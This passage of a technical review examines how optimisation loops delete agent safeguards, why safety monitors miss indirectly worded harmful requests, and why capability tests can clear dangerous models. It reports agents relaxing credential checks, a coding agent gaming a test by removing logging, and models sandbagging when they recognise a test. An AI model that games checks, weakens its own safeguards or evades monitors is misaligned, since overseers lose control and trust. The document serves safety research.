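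In 27 AppWorld loops with DeepSeek, no deletion changed success by much more than one standard error. Simple acceptance passed 48% of the proposed deletions, split-half 44% and the paired test 4%. Five of six loops ended unprotected under simple acceptance, including four with no safeguards left, compared with two of six under split-half and none under the paired test. The loops that used simple acceptance did not improve at ordinary tasks either. Their final harnesses solved 35.8% of these tasks in the final test, compared with 40.0% for the original.

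The paired test only slows the loss of safeguards. In projections by So and colleagues, the chance of ending unprotected under this test rises from 0.3% after 8 generations to 19% after 64 and 77% after 200. The test also blocks most of the useful changes. An edit with a real gain of 7.5 points passed 8% of the time, compared with 96% under simple acceptance.

### Deletions that pass because they help

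When an OpsSim agent can take only three steps per ticket, following the safeguards uses up steps it needs for the work. DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tickets with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Asking the owner was the only safeguard that was enough by itself, but deleting it from the full harness produced a gain of 11.3 standard errors. The paired test is designed to accept such a gain, and 7 of its 12 loops ended unprotected. Across all the deletion experiments, the test accepted 9 of the 292 deletions with z below 1.645 and 46 of the 92 with z above 1.645.

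With four steps, the safeguards barely reduced success. To vary how much one safeguard reduced it, So and colleagues then had the owner leave some tickets unanswered. At reductions of 0, 3, 8, 15 and 32 percentage points, the paired test lost protection in 0, 0, 1, 6 and 4 of six loops, respectively.

Models also weakened safeguards when nobody planted the deletions. When So and colleagues asked models for a cheaper harness and let them rewrite it freely, seven of ten accepted edits to safety text relaxed a check. One proposed rewrite had the agent check an account only if it was already unsure who owned it. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that gamed a hallucination test, scoring well by removing the logging that the test relied on.

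### A larger test lets cheaper safeguards go

When the safeguard lowered the score by 15 points, the paired test allowed its deletion in all six harnesses with 40-task batches but in none with 20-task batches. The larger batches did worse because the standard error shrinks as 1/√n, so the test can detect smaller gains, and here the gain comes from deleting a safeguard.

The contrast is sharper under the exact test, which ignores tasks on which both harnesses succeed or both fail. For the remaining tasks, it computes the probability that fair coin flips would favour the new harness at least as strongly. In this experiment, the owner was silent on nine of the 60 ordinary tasks in the pool. The old harness failed those nine and the new one solved them, so a batch containing d of them gives a p-value of 1/2^d. Four give 0.063 and five give 0.031, so a significant result requires at least five.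 The chance of drawing five or more is 75% in a 40-task batch, which has about 36 ordinary tasks, and 8% in a 20-task batch with 18 ordinary tasks.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, criticise this exact test for being too cautious. At a nominal level of 5%, its false-positive rate averaged 0.9% with 10 to 30 pairs. They recommend a variant that counts only half the probability of the observed result. This variant is better at detecting gains in task success, which makes it worse for safety here. In the example, four silent-owner tasks would be enough for it, and the chance of deleting the safeguard with a 20-task batch would rise from 8% to 26%.

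Before running these loops, So and colleagues used a simulator to predict that protection would break at a penalty of about 20 points with 20 tasks, 9 with 40 and 3 with 120. The simulator predicted that about two of the six 20-task loops would lose protection, so it may be partly luck that none did. With 120 tasks, five of six loops lost protection at a penalty of 3 points, and five of six did at 8 points. With 40 tasks, none had lost it at 3 points and one had at 8. But the 120-task batches drew repeatedly from the same 60 ordinary tasks, and counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances. This problem does not affect the comparison between 20 and 40 tasks.

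Of the 177 predictions that So and colleagues registered, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. The predictions held in seven of the 14 tests behind the main claims. In three others the effect was in the predicted direction but fell short, in two it was stronger than predicted, and in two a harm-checking rule was weaker than predicted. The arithmetic supports luck as the explanation for the AppWorld losses, but they proposed it only after a predicted effect of real gains failed to replicate.

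### Reusing the harness with a weaker model

The table shows how the final AppWorld harnesses did with DeepSeek, the model used in the loops, and how often they misused credentials with Qwen3-30B. Each row covers six loops.

| Rule | Loops that ended unprotected | Mean final margin | Ordinary tasks solved, DeepSeek | Misuse, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 5 | 0.33 | 36% | 48% |
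| Harm veto | 1 | 0.83 | 41% | 40% |
| Large harm audit | 0 | 1.17 | 44% | 21% |
| Margin check | 0 | 1.33 | 37% | 4% |
| Paired test | 0 | 1.83 | 39% | 0.4% |

The large harm audit kept every loop protected, but five of its six final harnesses had a margin of only 1. It did much better in a version of OpsSim with exactly one safeguard against each trap. There it rejected all 23 deletions that simple acceptance had let through, because each deletion caused harm the audit could observe.

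Qwen3-30B relies mainly on the owner label. It misused credentials in 89 of 200 runs when the final harness had lost the label, in 9 of 40 when the label was the only safeguard left, and in 2 of 200 when the harness had kept the label and at least one other safeguard. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of other models, also found that naming the owner reduced misuse, from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1.

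Qwen3-30B solves only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few operators would choose it for this work. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol are more capable. With these models, among harnesses that were still protected with DeepSeek, those accepted under the other rules did only 2.5 points more harm than those accepted under the paired test. Strong models also avoided most of the harms that So and colleagues tested in three other environments, even without written safeguards. The lost safety margin matters mostly when the next model depends more on written safeguards than the last one did.

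Adding text can cause a similar problem. So and colleagues ran the GEPA prompt optimiser three times with task success as the only score. It kept every credential rule word for word, but in two runs it rewrote the notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored password. Agents using those two harnesses did no harm with DeepSeek but misused credentials in 2 and 5 of 40 runs with Qwen3-30B. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of updates to different parts of a harness, such as its memory and its tools. Each update was safe by itself, but 22 of 157 pairs were unsafe on a set of banking tasks and 19 of 1,243 were unsafe on a broader benchmark.

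### Remedies that kept the margin

The simplest remedy is to make the safety text read-only. In four AppWorld loops with free rewriting, this kept all the safeguards, and the final harnesses solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks, more than under any other rule. Misuse with Qwen3-30B was 1.9%. In three-step OpsSim, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six loops protected but lowered success by 5 points. But the developer has to know which text matters, and frozen text can still lose its effect. For example, one AppWorld loop added a tip elsewhere that discouraged extra account checks.

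The margin check also kept all six loops protected in three-step OpsSim, but it lowered success by 35 points because it retained three safeguards. It tests whether safeguards can be removed, and it can miss changes in their wording. In all three AppWorld loops with free rewriting, it let the match rule weaken.

### The part that is a winner's curse

If the gate could measure task success without error, it would reject a deletion that made no difference, because the result would be a tie. No safeguards would then be lost to the winner's curse, but the gate would still accept any deletion that raised success even slightly.

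Simulations by So and colleagues show this difference. They replaced the paired test with an anytime-valid test of the kind ZayxShawn proposed, which limits false acceptances however often the gate checks the results. Over 64 generations, the chance of ending unprotected fell from 21% to 1% in AppWorld, where deletions pass by luck. It fell only from 84% to 71% in three-step OpsSim, where deletions bring real gains. In the free-rewriting experiments, the accepted edits to safety text were also mostly real improvements in task success. They gained 9.5 points on the gate's own tasks and 7.5 on fresh ones, although the 95% interval for the second figure runs from 0.7 to 16.3.

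Correcting the success score can't reveal a lost margin, because the score doesn't measure margin. A gate that measures margin directly is also subject to the winner's curse. The margin check runs the harness 30 times without each remaining safeguard, and a harness that would do harm in 10% of cases passes that test 18% of the time. In AppWorld, four of the check's 22 decisions were false acceptances, and four of its six final harnesses had a margin of 1 instead of 2.

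## Safety monitors and the harmful items below their alarm threshold

A safety monitor is an acceptance gate that lets an item through unless its suspicion score is above the alarm threshold. Because a high score counts against an item, a harmful item is more likely to get through when error lowers its score. Monitors usually work alongside other safeguards, most importantly the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. As with the safeguards in an agent's harness, the protection a monitor adds depends on which harmful items the other safeguards miss.

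### Setting the threshold on harmless items

Operators often set the threshold using harmless items alone. For example, they might score 10,000 harmless requests and set the threshold so that 100 of them score above it. The monitor then has a false-positive rate of exactly 1% on that pool and about 1% on new requests of the same kind. With 10,000 requests, the rate on new requests will usually be within 0.2 percentage points of the target. With only 200 requests and a target of 5%, it can easily be off by 3 percentage points.

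This procedure controls how often the monitor interrupts harmless users. It doesn't control recall, which the operator has to measure separately on harmful items.

### What passes, per million requests

Let π be the base rate (the share of all requests that are harmful), R the recall and f the false-positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the share of harmful requests among those that pass is

π(1 − R) / (π(1 − R) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

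The table applies this to a million requests with a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Base rate | Recall | Harmful requests that pass | Harmful share of passed requests | Harmful share of flagged requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1,000 | 1 in 980 | 48% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 5,000 | 1 in 200 | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 1 in 9,900 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 1 in 2,000 | 5% |

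When harm is rare, the harmful share of passed requests is roughly π(1 − R), so a monitor with 90% recall reduces it about tenfold. But a low share doesn't prove that the monitor is good, because a service with no monitor and a base rate of 1 in 9,900 would have as low a share as the service in the third row.

The false-positive rate has almost no effect on that share, but it largely determines how much work the alarms create. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing. If the false-positive rate is 1.5% instead of 1%, the team must review about 250 more harmless emails a day.

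### Harmful items that pass look harmless

Suppose the suspicion scores of harmless requests are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. The scores of harmful requests are normal with the same standard deviation and a mean of 3.61, so the monitor catches 90% of them. The 10% it misses have an average score of 1.85, which is 1.76 below the average for all harmful requests. If all harmful requests are equally dangerous, the whole gap is error, but if half of the variance in their scores reflects real differences in danger, half of the gap is error.

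Such scores are accurate for the requests as a group. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 1 in 850 requests that score 1.85 is harmful. The score is misleading only for the harmful ones, and it can't distinguish them from harmless requests with the same score. To halve the number of misses, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 1.96. Per million requests, that would catch 50 more harmful ones and add about 14,800 false alarms.

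### Cut-offs chosen because they looked best

Some developers instead try many thresholds on a labelled sample and keep the one that best separates harmful from harmless items. The accuracy measured at that threshold is too high on average, because the threshold was chosen for scoring well on that sample. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because they often choose cut-offs for diagnostic tests the same way.

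In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated tests with a true sensitivity and specificity of 84%. Sensitivity is the medical term for recall, and specificity is the share of healthy people the test correctly clears. At the cut-off that looked best in each study's data, both appeared to be about 90% in studies of 40 patients and 86% in studies of 200.

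Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, found the same effect in real data. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants and treated the pool as the whole population. The best cut-off in the pool, judged by the sum of sensitivity and specificity, was a score of 8 or higher. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and picked the cut-off that performed best in each sample.

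The reported sensitivity exceeded the true sensitivity at a cut-off of 8 by an average of 6.4 points in samples of 100 people, 4.9 in samples of 200, 2.2 in samples of 500 and 1.8 in samples of 1,000. The reported specificity stayed within 1 point of the true value. Only about a tenth of the participants had depression, so a sample of 100 contained about ten people from whom to estimate sensitivity. The cut-offs chosen in samples of that size ranged from 2 to 21. When Levis and colleagues used a cut-off of 8 in every sample, the average bias almost disappeared.

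These figures slightly understate the problem because they compare the reported accuracy with that of the best cut-off, and the chosen cut-off was often worse. No cut-off has a higher true sum of sensitivity and specificity than a cut-off of 8, so the reported sum in samples of 100 was at least 7 points too high on average.

A developer with a few dozen harmful examples should expect errors of a similar size. The developer can avoid this bias by setting the threshold on harmless items and measuring recall on separate harmful ones, because recall then doesn't affect which threshold is chosen.

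### A model's refusal followed by a monitor

Even an unbiased recall estimate can mislead if it counts harmful requests that the model would have refused anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, therefore measured recall separately for requests the model refuses and requests it answers.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and produced three versions of each, with indirect, direct and blunt wording. The versions differed only in how openly they stated the aim. Gemma-4-31B-IT, the model the monitors were meant to protect, responded to each version eight times. A request counted as answered if at least one response gave the harmful help.

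Seven monitors scored the same requests. Four were text classifiers, and the other three used Gemma's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a request. Each monitor's threshold flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Every monitor flagged fewer requests when the wording was less explicit. The table gives recall for the indirect wording. Gemma refused 344 requests in the blunt version but answered them in a softer one, and the last column counts how many of these also got past the monitor.

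| Monitor | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Ratio | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard (text) | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (text) | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| Linear probe (activations) | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe (activations) | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
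| Latent Guard (activations) | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |

All seven monitors did worse on the answered requests. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the difference was small with indirect wording, but its ratio rose to 2.0 with direct wording, where only 71 requests were answered.

Karne tested whether the indirect requests were simply milder, in which case Gemma would have been right to answer them and the monitor right to let them pass. Two automated graders judged the answers against the original requests. For 297 of the 344 requests, both graders rated at least one answer harmful. Two human annotators each read 200 of the answers and rated nearly all of them harmful.

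### Shared error between the two filters

Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests in indirect wording, and the model answers about 525 of them. The linear probe flags 43% of all such requests but only 21% of those the model answers, so about 415 get past both the model's refusal and the probe. If the probe flagged 43% of the answered requests too, about 300 would get past both.

If one filter misses a share a of harmful items and another misses a share b, the share that both miss is

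a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. In this example ρ is nearly 0.5. Testing the monitor separately gives b but not ρ, so the developer has to run both filters on the same items.

The correlation arises because explicit wording makes the model more likely to refuse and also raises the monitor's score. All three versions of a request ask for the same thing, so it is an error for the monitor to give the indirect version a lower score, and for the model to be less likely to refuse it. Most of the monitors repeat this error every time they score the request.

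Karne found signs of this inside the models, partly by measuring how far Gemma's activations lay in a direction associated with harm, in standard deviations of harmless prompts. Among indirectly worded requests, those Gemma refused averaged 3.1 and those it answered averaged 1.2. Latent Guard flags requests that score above 2.1 on the same measurement, so it mainly flags those Gemma would refuse.

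The text classifiers had no access to Gemma's activations, but a similar measurement inside Qwen3Guard also fell as the wording softened. Karne then shifted Qwen3Guard's activations by the average difference between an indirect and a blunt request, leaving the text unchanged. With this shift, Qwen3Guard flagged 100% of the answered indirect requests, up from 26%. A random shift of the same size had no effect. Karne treats this only as supporting evidence because it comes from one classifier and one kind of intervention.

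### Lowering the threshold, adding monitors or retraining

Allowing more false alarms greatly helped some monitors. At a false-positive rate of 10%, WildGuard missed 39 of the 344 requests instead of 177, but Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. Every monitor continued to catch refused requests more often than answered ones.

Karne also combined the monitors in pairs, flagging a request if either monitor did. With each monitor at its own 1% threshold, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best single monitor. But that pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone would have missed 116. When Karne raised the thresholds so that each pair flagged at most 1% in total, no pair did better than the best single monitor, and all seven together missed 184. Averaging the scores of two monitors beat the best single monitor for only one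 of the 21 pairs, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed 133.

Shared error between the monitors explains only a little of this. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than independent errors would predict, but never by more than 23 requests. Even with independent errors, the best pair would have missed 149, hardly fewer than the best monitor alone. Stacking lost detections mainly because each monitor needed a stricter threshold to stay within the shared limit on false alarms. Gemma had also already failed to refuse the 344 requests, so the error the monitors share with Gemma had raised all their miss rates before Karne paired them.

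Retraining was more effective. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each in all three wordings, and reset its threshold to 1%. Recall on answered requests that were not in the training data rose from 24% to 89%, but the monitor also flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, up from 0.4%. When only the harmful training requests came in all three wordings, recall reached 98%, but the monitor flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, apparently because it had learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm.

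### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that flags 1% of a harmless sample can flag more than 1% of future items by chance. Conformal calibration corrects for this by treating the new item as one more member of the sample. If n harmless items have scores, the new item gets the value

p = (1 + number of harmless items that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

and the monitor flags it if p is at most the target rate. Bista and colleagues used 2,000 harmless emails and a target of 1%, so their method flags an email only if at most 19 of the 2,000 score as high. If the new harmless email comes from the same source as the 2,000, it is equally likely to have any rank among them, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

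When Claude Sonnet 4 scored the emails, a threshold tuned on validation data to the same 1% target as the conformal rule had a false-positive rate of 4.0% on the test set. The conformal rule had a rate of 0.8%, but its recall was 87.5%, compared with 93.8% for the tuned threshold. With GPT-4o, the conformal rule reduced the false-positive rate from 1.5% to 0.1% and recall from 88.7% to 56.4%.

Those large changes are probably due more to coarse scores than to chance. Claude used only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10, so a threshold has to include or exclude a large group of emails with the same score. The validation set had 1,705 harmless emails, which is too many for a true rate of 4% to look like 1% by luck. A fine-tuned classifier with 1,176 different scores had almost the same results under both rules.

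The conformal guarantee is an average over the calibration samples an operator might draw. Suppose an operator has 99 harmless items, a target of 1% and continuous scores. The rule then flags only items that score above all 99. The true false-positive rate averages 1% across samples, but it exceeds 1% in 37% of them and 2% in 14%.

An operator who wants 95% confidence that the actual threshold meets the target false-positive rate, α, needs more data. If the threshold is the highest of m harmless scores, its true false-positive rate exceeds α only when all m scores fall in the lowest 1 − α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)^m. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) uses this to calculate that a 10% target requires at least 29 independent harmless cases and a 5% target at least 59. By the same formula, a 1% target requires 299. With fewer cases, no threshold can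 meet the target with 95% confidence. One of Gao's experiments, on an agent using customer-management software, had only 23 harmless cases, so the monitor could not raise any alarms.

The calibration cases have to match the unit in which the operator counts false alarms. If a monitor checks an agent at every step and has a false-positive rate of 5% per check, it will raise a false alarm in 40% of harmless tasks with ten independent checks. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, avoid this problem by calibrating on whole outputs. Their monitor gets a safety score after each step of a model's output and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold to keep the rate of false alarms per output within a chosen limit, either on average or with a chosen level of confidence.

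In tests on maths solutions and harmful conversations, these thresholds kept false alarms within the target. How many unsafe outputs they caught depended on the classifier that supplied the scores. With a classifier trained for the task, the monitor caught nearly all the harmful answers in one dataset. With Llama Guard on another set of conversations, it always caught less than 80%. The guarantee covers false alarms, but limiting the share of harmful items among those that pass requires a different kind of rule.

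### When the harmless traffic changes

All these guarantees assume that new harmless items resemble the ones used for calibration. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with five detectors of attempts to bypass a model's safety training, each on four language models. They set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions and applied them to real users' prompts from WildChat. The false-positive rate was above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations.

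On another set of real prompts, a detector called MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on the model. This happened because the real prompts tended to get higher scores than the curated ones. The small size of the calibration set, 200 instructions, was not the cause, since calibrating on equally few real prompts gave lower false-positive rates.

Recalibrating the threshold on real prompts fixes the false-positive rate but lowers recall. On Llama-2, MTK appeared to have a 5% false-positive rate and an average recall of 96.5%, but the same threshold flagged 23.6% of harmless real prompts. After recalibration, the false-positive rate was 5.4%, but average recall was only 57.0%.

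One collection of real prompts may not represent another either. Karne's thresholds, set to flag 1% of WildChat prompts, flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from a second collection of real chats. Resetting them to flag 1% of the second collection raised WildGuard's misses from 177 to 258 out of 344, and Qwen3Guard's from 245 to 330. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), a threshold set to flag 5% of one set of harmless prompts flagged 27% to 31% of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Calibrating on part of XSTest lowered the rate on the rest to about 5%.

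Gao's thresholds were meant to give false alarms on 10% of harmless cases, but they gave 18.7% to 20.0% on 75 new ones, even though these came from the same benchmark of agent tasks as the calibration cases. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a rate of 18.7% or higher less than 0.2% of the time, so the new cases must have differed from the old ones in some way that affected their scores.

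The way an operator collects harmless items can create such a difference. Bista and colleagues point out that confirmed-harmless emails are not a random sample, because the system cleared many of them automatically. If only cleared items enter the pool, the harmless items with the highest scores are missing, and the new threshold will be too low. Harmful items that enter the pool by mistake make it too high. If 0.5% of the pool is harmful and scores above the threshold, a monitor that flags 1% of the pool flags only about 0.5% of harmless items, which lowers its recall.

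*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes a second alarm that goes off when the distribution of a monitor's recent scores changes. It also tests a method for adjusting the monitor automatically after such a change, but the method has no guarantee and often failed. Scores alone can't show whether the service is receiving more harmful requests or just different harmless ones. To reset the threshold, the operator needs items from current traffic that someone has checked and found harmless.

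## Tests that clear a model of dangerous capabilities

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or automate AI research. In these tests a low score is good. The score S is the share of trials in which the model succeeds at a dangerous task, and the developer clears the model if S is at or below the threshold c. The true value T is the model's success rate over unlimited trials with a skilled and determined user. Errors that lower the score make a model more likely to be cleared, so models that clear the test are on average more capable than their scores indicate.

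Safety monitors have the same reversal, but they classify each request separately, whereas a capability test is used to make one decision about a whole model, often from a few dozen trials.

### At most one success in fifty trials

Suppose half of the candidate models succeed at a dangerous task 1% of the time, which the developer considers acceptable, and the other half succeed 8% of the time, which it does not. The developer runs 50 independent trials and clears any model with at most one success. A model with success rate p clears with probability

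(1 − p)^50 + 50 × p × (1 − p)^49

| True success rate | Share of these models that clear | Mean score of those that clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.1% | 0.7% |
| 8% | 8.3% | 1.6% |

About one in 12 of the cleared models is therefore dangerous. Each of these dangerous models scores 0% or 2%, at most a quarter of its true success rate. Across all the cleared models, the average score is 0.75% and the average true rate is 1.58%.

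A verdict of "cleared" leaves out how many successes the model had. Of models with no successes, 2.5% are dangerous, compared with 18% of models with exactly one.

### When testers fail to draw out the capability

The example assumes that the testers get the model to do its best. If they don't, the score is too low for a reason that has nothing to do with chance. The model may refuse the task, or lack the time and tools that a real attacker would give it, or underperform on purpose because it recognises the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a 2024 paper, describes test results as lower bounds for this reason: a success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't. (Other faults, such as lenient grading or test questions that appeared in the training data, can make a score too high.)

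Suppose the testers elicit only half of the successes each model is capable of, so that the dangerous models succeed in 4% of trials and the others in 0.5%. The test now clears 40% of the dangerous models instead of 8%, and 29% of the cleared models are dangerous. The cleared models have an average true rate of 3.04% and an average score of 0.68%. Poor elicitation accounts for 1.52 of the gap of 2.36 percentage points, and selection on chance error accounts for the other 0.84.

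Running more trials reduces only the error due to chance. If testers drew out half of the dangerous models' successes, a test with 500 trials and a limit of ten successes would clear 1% of those models. But if testers drew out only a tenth, the models would succeed in 0.8% of trials, which is below the threshold. The 50-trial test would then clear 94% of them, and the 500-trial test would clear more than 99%.

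Anthropic had this problem when it tested its model Claude Mythos 5.1 for biological risks in 2026. Refusals lowered the scores on several tests, so Anthropic ran those tests on an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed. Anthropic also suspects that the earlier version had worse scientific judgment than the final model, which matters because poor judgment was one of the main reasons for clearing the model. Anthropic observed similar weaknesses in the final model but says that the difference between the versions modestly reduces its confidence.

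*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, questions the resource limit in one test, which gave the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens of text to design RNA sequences. The reviewers estimate that the people it competed against had two to ten times as many resources, and ask Anthropic to raise the limit or show how the score changes with it.

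A developer can measure how well its testers draw out a capability by having them test a model known to have it and recording how often they succeed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a failed campaign provides once that success rate is known. If a team of testers gets the harmful result from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the team succeeds equally often with both kinds, its failure provides no evidence. According to Kaur, laboratories often have suitable reference models but almost never report the testers' success rate on them. The rate would mislead if the new model hid its abilities during tests and the reference model did not.

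### What a run without successes establishes

A model with success rate p gets through n independent trials without a success with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound after zero successes:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model fails all 50 trials, the upper bound on its success rate is 5.8%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 trials without a success. Testing a monitor against a 1% false-positive target takes the same number of harmless cases, because the formula is the same.

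Kaur applies the bound to public sets of harmful prompts, where a "success" is a harmful answer. The table includes the chance that a model gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts.

| True harm rate | Clean results needed for a bound this low | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 95% |

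If a model gives no harmful responses on AdvBench, that is good evidence against a harm rate of 1% but almost none against a rate of 0.01%. Low rates still matter if an attacker can try repeatedly and recognise a success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

The 95% confidence applies to the procedure before anyone sees the result, and it may not hold among only the models that clear. In the 50-trial test, the upper bound is 5.8% after no successes and 9.1% after one. A model with a true rate of 10% clears only 3.4% of the time, but whenever it does, the bound is too low. So the developer can say that such a model would rarely clear, but not that the bound for a cleared model has a 95% chance of being right.

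The trials also have to be independent. If a set of 520 prompts consists of 52 groups of ten similar ones, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the set provides only as much information as about 274 independent prompts. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, adapting each to the last answer, has run only one trial. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer judged worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers could not work out the harm rate per answer.

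Even a precise bound applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Kaur found that the prompts within public benchmarks are more than three times as similar to each other as to ordinary users' messages. Because the comparison used messages from ordinary use, it doesn't show how well the benchmark prompts represent real attacks.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat clearance as a hypothesis test in which the developer must reject the claim that the success rate is at or above a safety threshold. By this standard, several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them. A sequential version, which checks the evidence as trials come in and stops once there is enough, needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

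### Comparing two models takes a larger test

It takes 299 clean results to show that a model's harm rate is below 1%. Comparing two models takes far more. If their harm rates are 1% and 0.5%, a test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to detect the difference 80% of the time. Kaur calculated the chance of detecting this difference, known as the test's power, for eight public suites. Power ranged from 14.9% for the 250 prompts of XSTest to 59.3% for the 2,100 questions of SafetyBench, and was 22.6% for AdvBench.

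These figures depend only on the number of items and an assumed harm rate, so they don't rank the suites by quality. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and measure excessive refusal. Seven of the eight suites are still large enough to bound a single model's harm rate at 1%.

Developers often clear a new model by comparing it with an old one. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among leading AI companies, calls this a relative capability assessment. For example, a developer may check whether the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer already considers safe. This rule is much stricter than one that requires only "no significant difference". Under the weaker rule, if a new model has a harm rate of 1% and the old one 0.5%, a comparison on AdvBench will miss the doubling about 77% of the time. A developer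 who applies the weaker rule to each release could clear a series of small increases without detecting any of them.

Small changes to a test can also reverse a comparison. Anthropic updated a set of virology questions with images. Claude Opus 5 outscored Claude Mythos 5 on the old version, 0.59 to 0.56, but Mythos 5 outscored Opus 5 on the new one, 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

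Human trials can also miss dangerous capabilities if they have too few participants. These trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Suppose 10% of novices succeed alone and 30% succeed with the model. A trial with 20 people per group would miss a significant difference at least half the time. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, find that existing uplift studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have too few participants. They recommend recruiting enough people to detect the smallest worrying effect 95% of the time. To claim safety, a developer should then have to use an equivalence test to show that the effect lies within limits set in advance.

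Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend lenient corrections when a study tests many outcomes, while Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose corrections that make each test stricter. The two recommendations are compatible because the tests start from opposite assumptions. Researchers running an uplift study usually assume that the model is harmless and look for evidence of danger, so a stricter test misses more dangers. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi assume that the capability is present until the trials show otherwise, so a stricter test clears fewer models.

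### How companies turn results into a decision

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve AI companies had published for managing severe risks against 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The thresholds often used words like "severe" without a measurable condition, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed one.

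One difficulty is that nobody can safely test the capability itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that testers cannot directly check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they can only use substitutes, such as a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic compared automated test results with numerical cut-offs for "notable" capability.

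| Test | Cut-off | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| DNA designs that evade screening | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| RNA design and prediction | Mean above the 75th percentile of 57 people | Above it on both measures |
| Predicting which viral shells assemble | More accurate than a standard protein model | More accurate |

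The first three tests concern CB-1 and the last two CB-2. Some of the cut-offs would be hard for even a capable model to reach. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting all the criteria for each pathogen would reach ten out of ten only 35% of the time. Anthropic plans to retire this ten-pathogen test because it doubts that the results show whether the designs would work biologically. On the RNA task, the cut-off applies to the mean of eight attempts, but a user who could tell which attempt was best would benefit from the maximum. On prediction, one of the model's attempts beat the best human.

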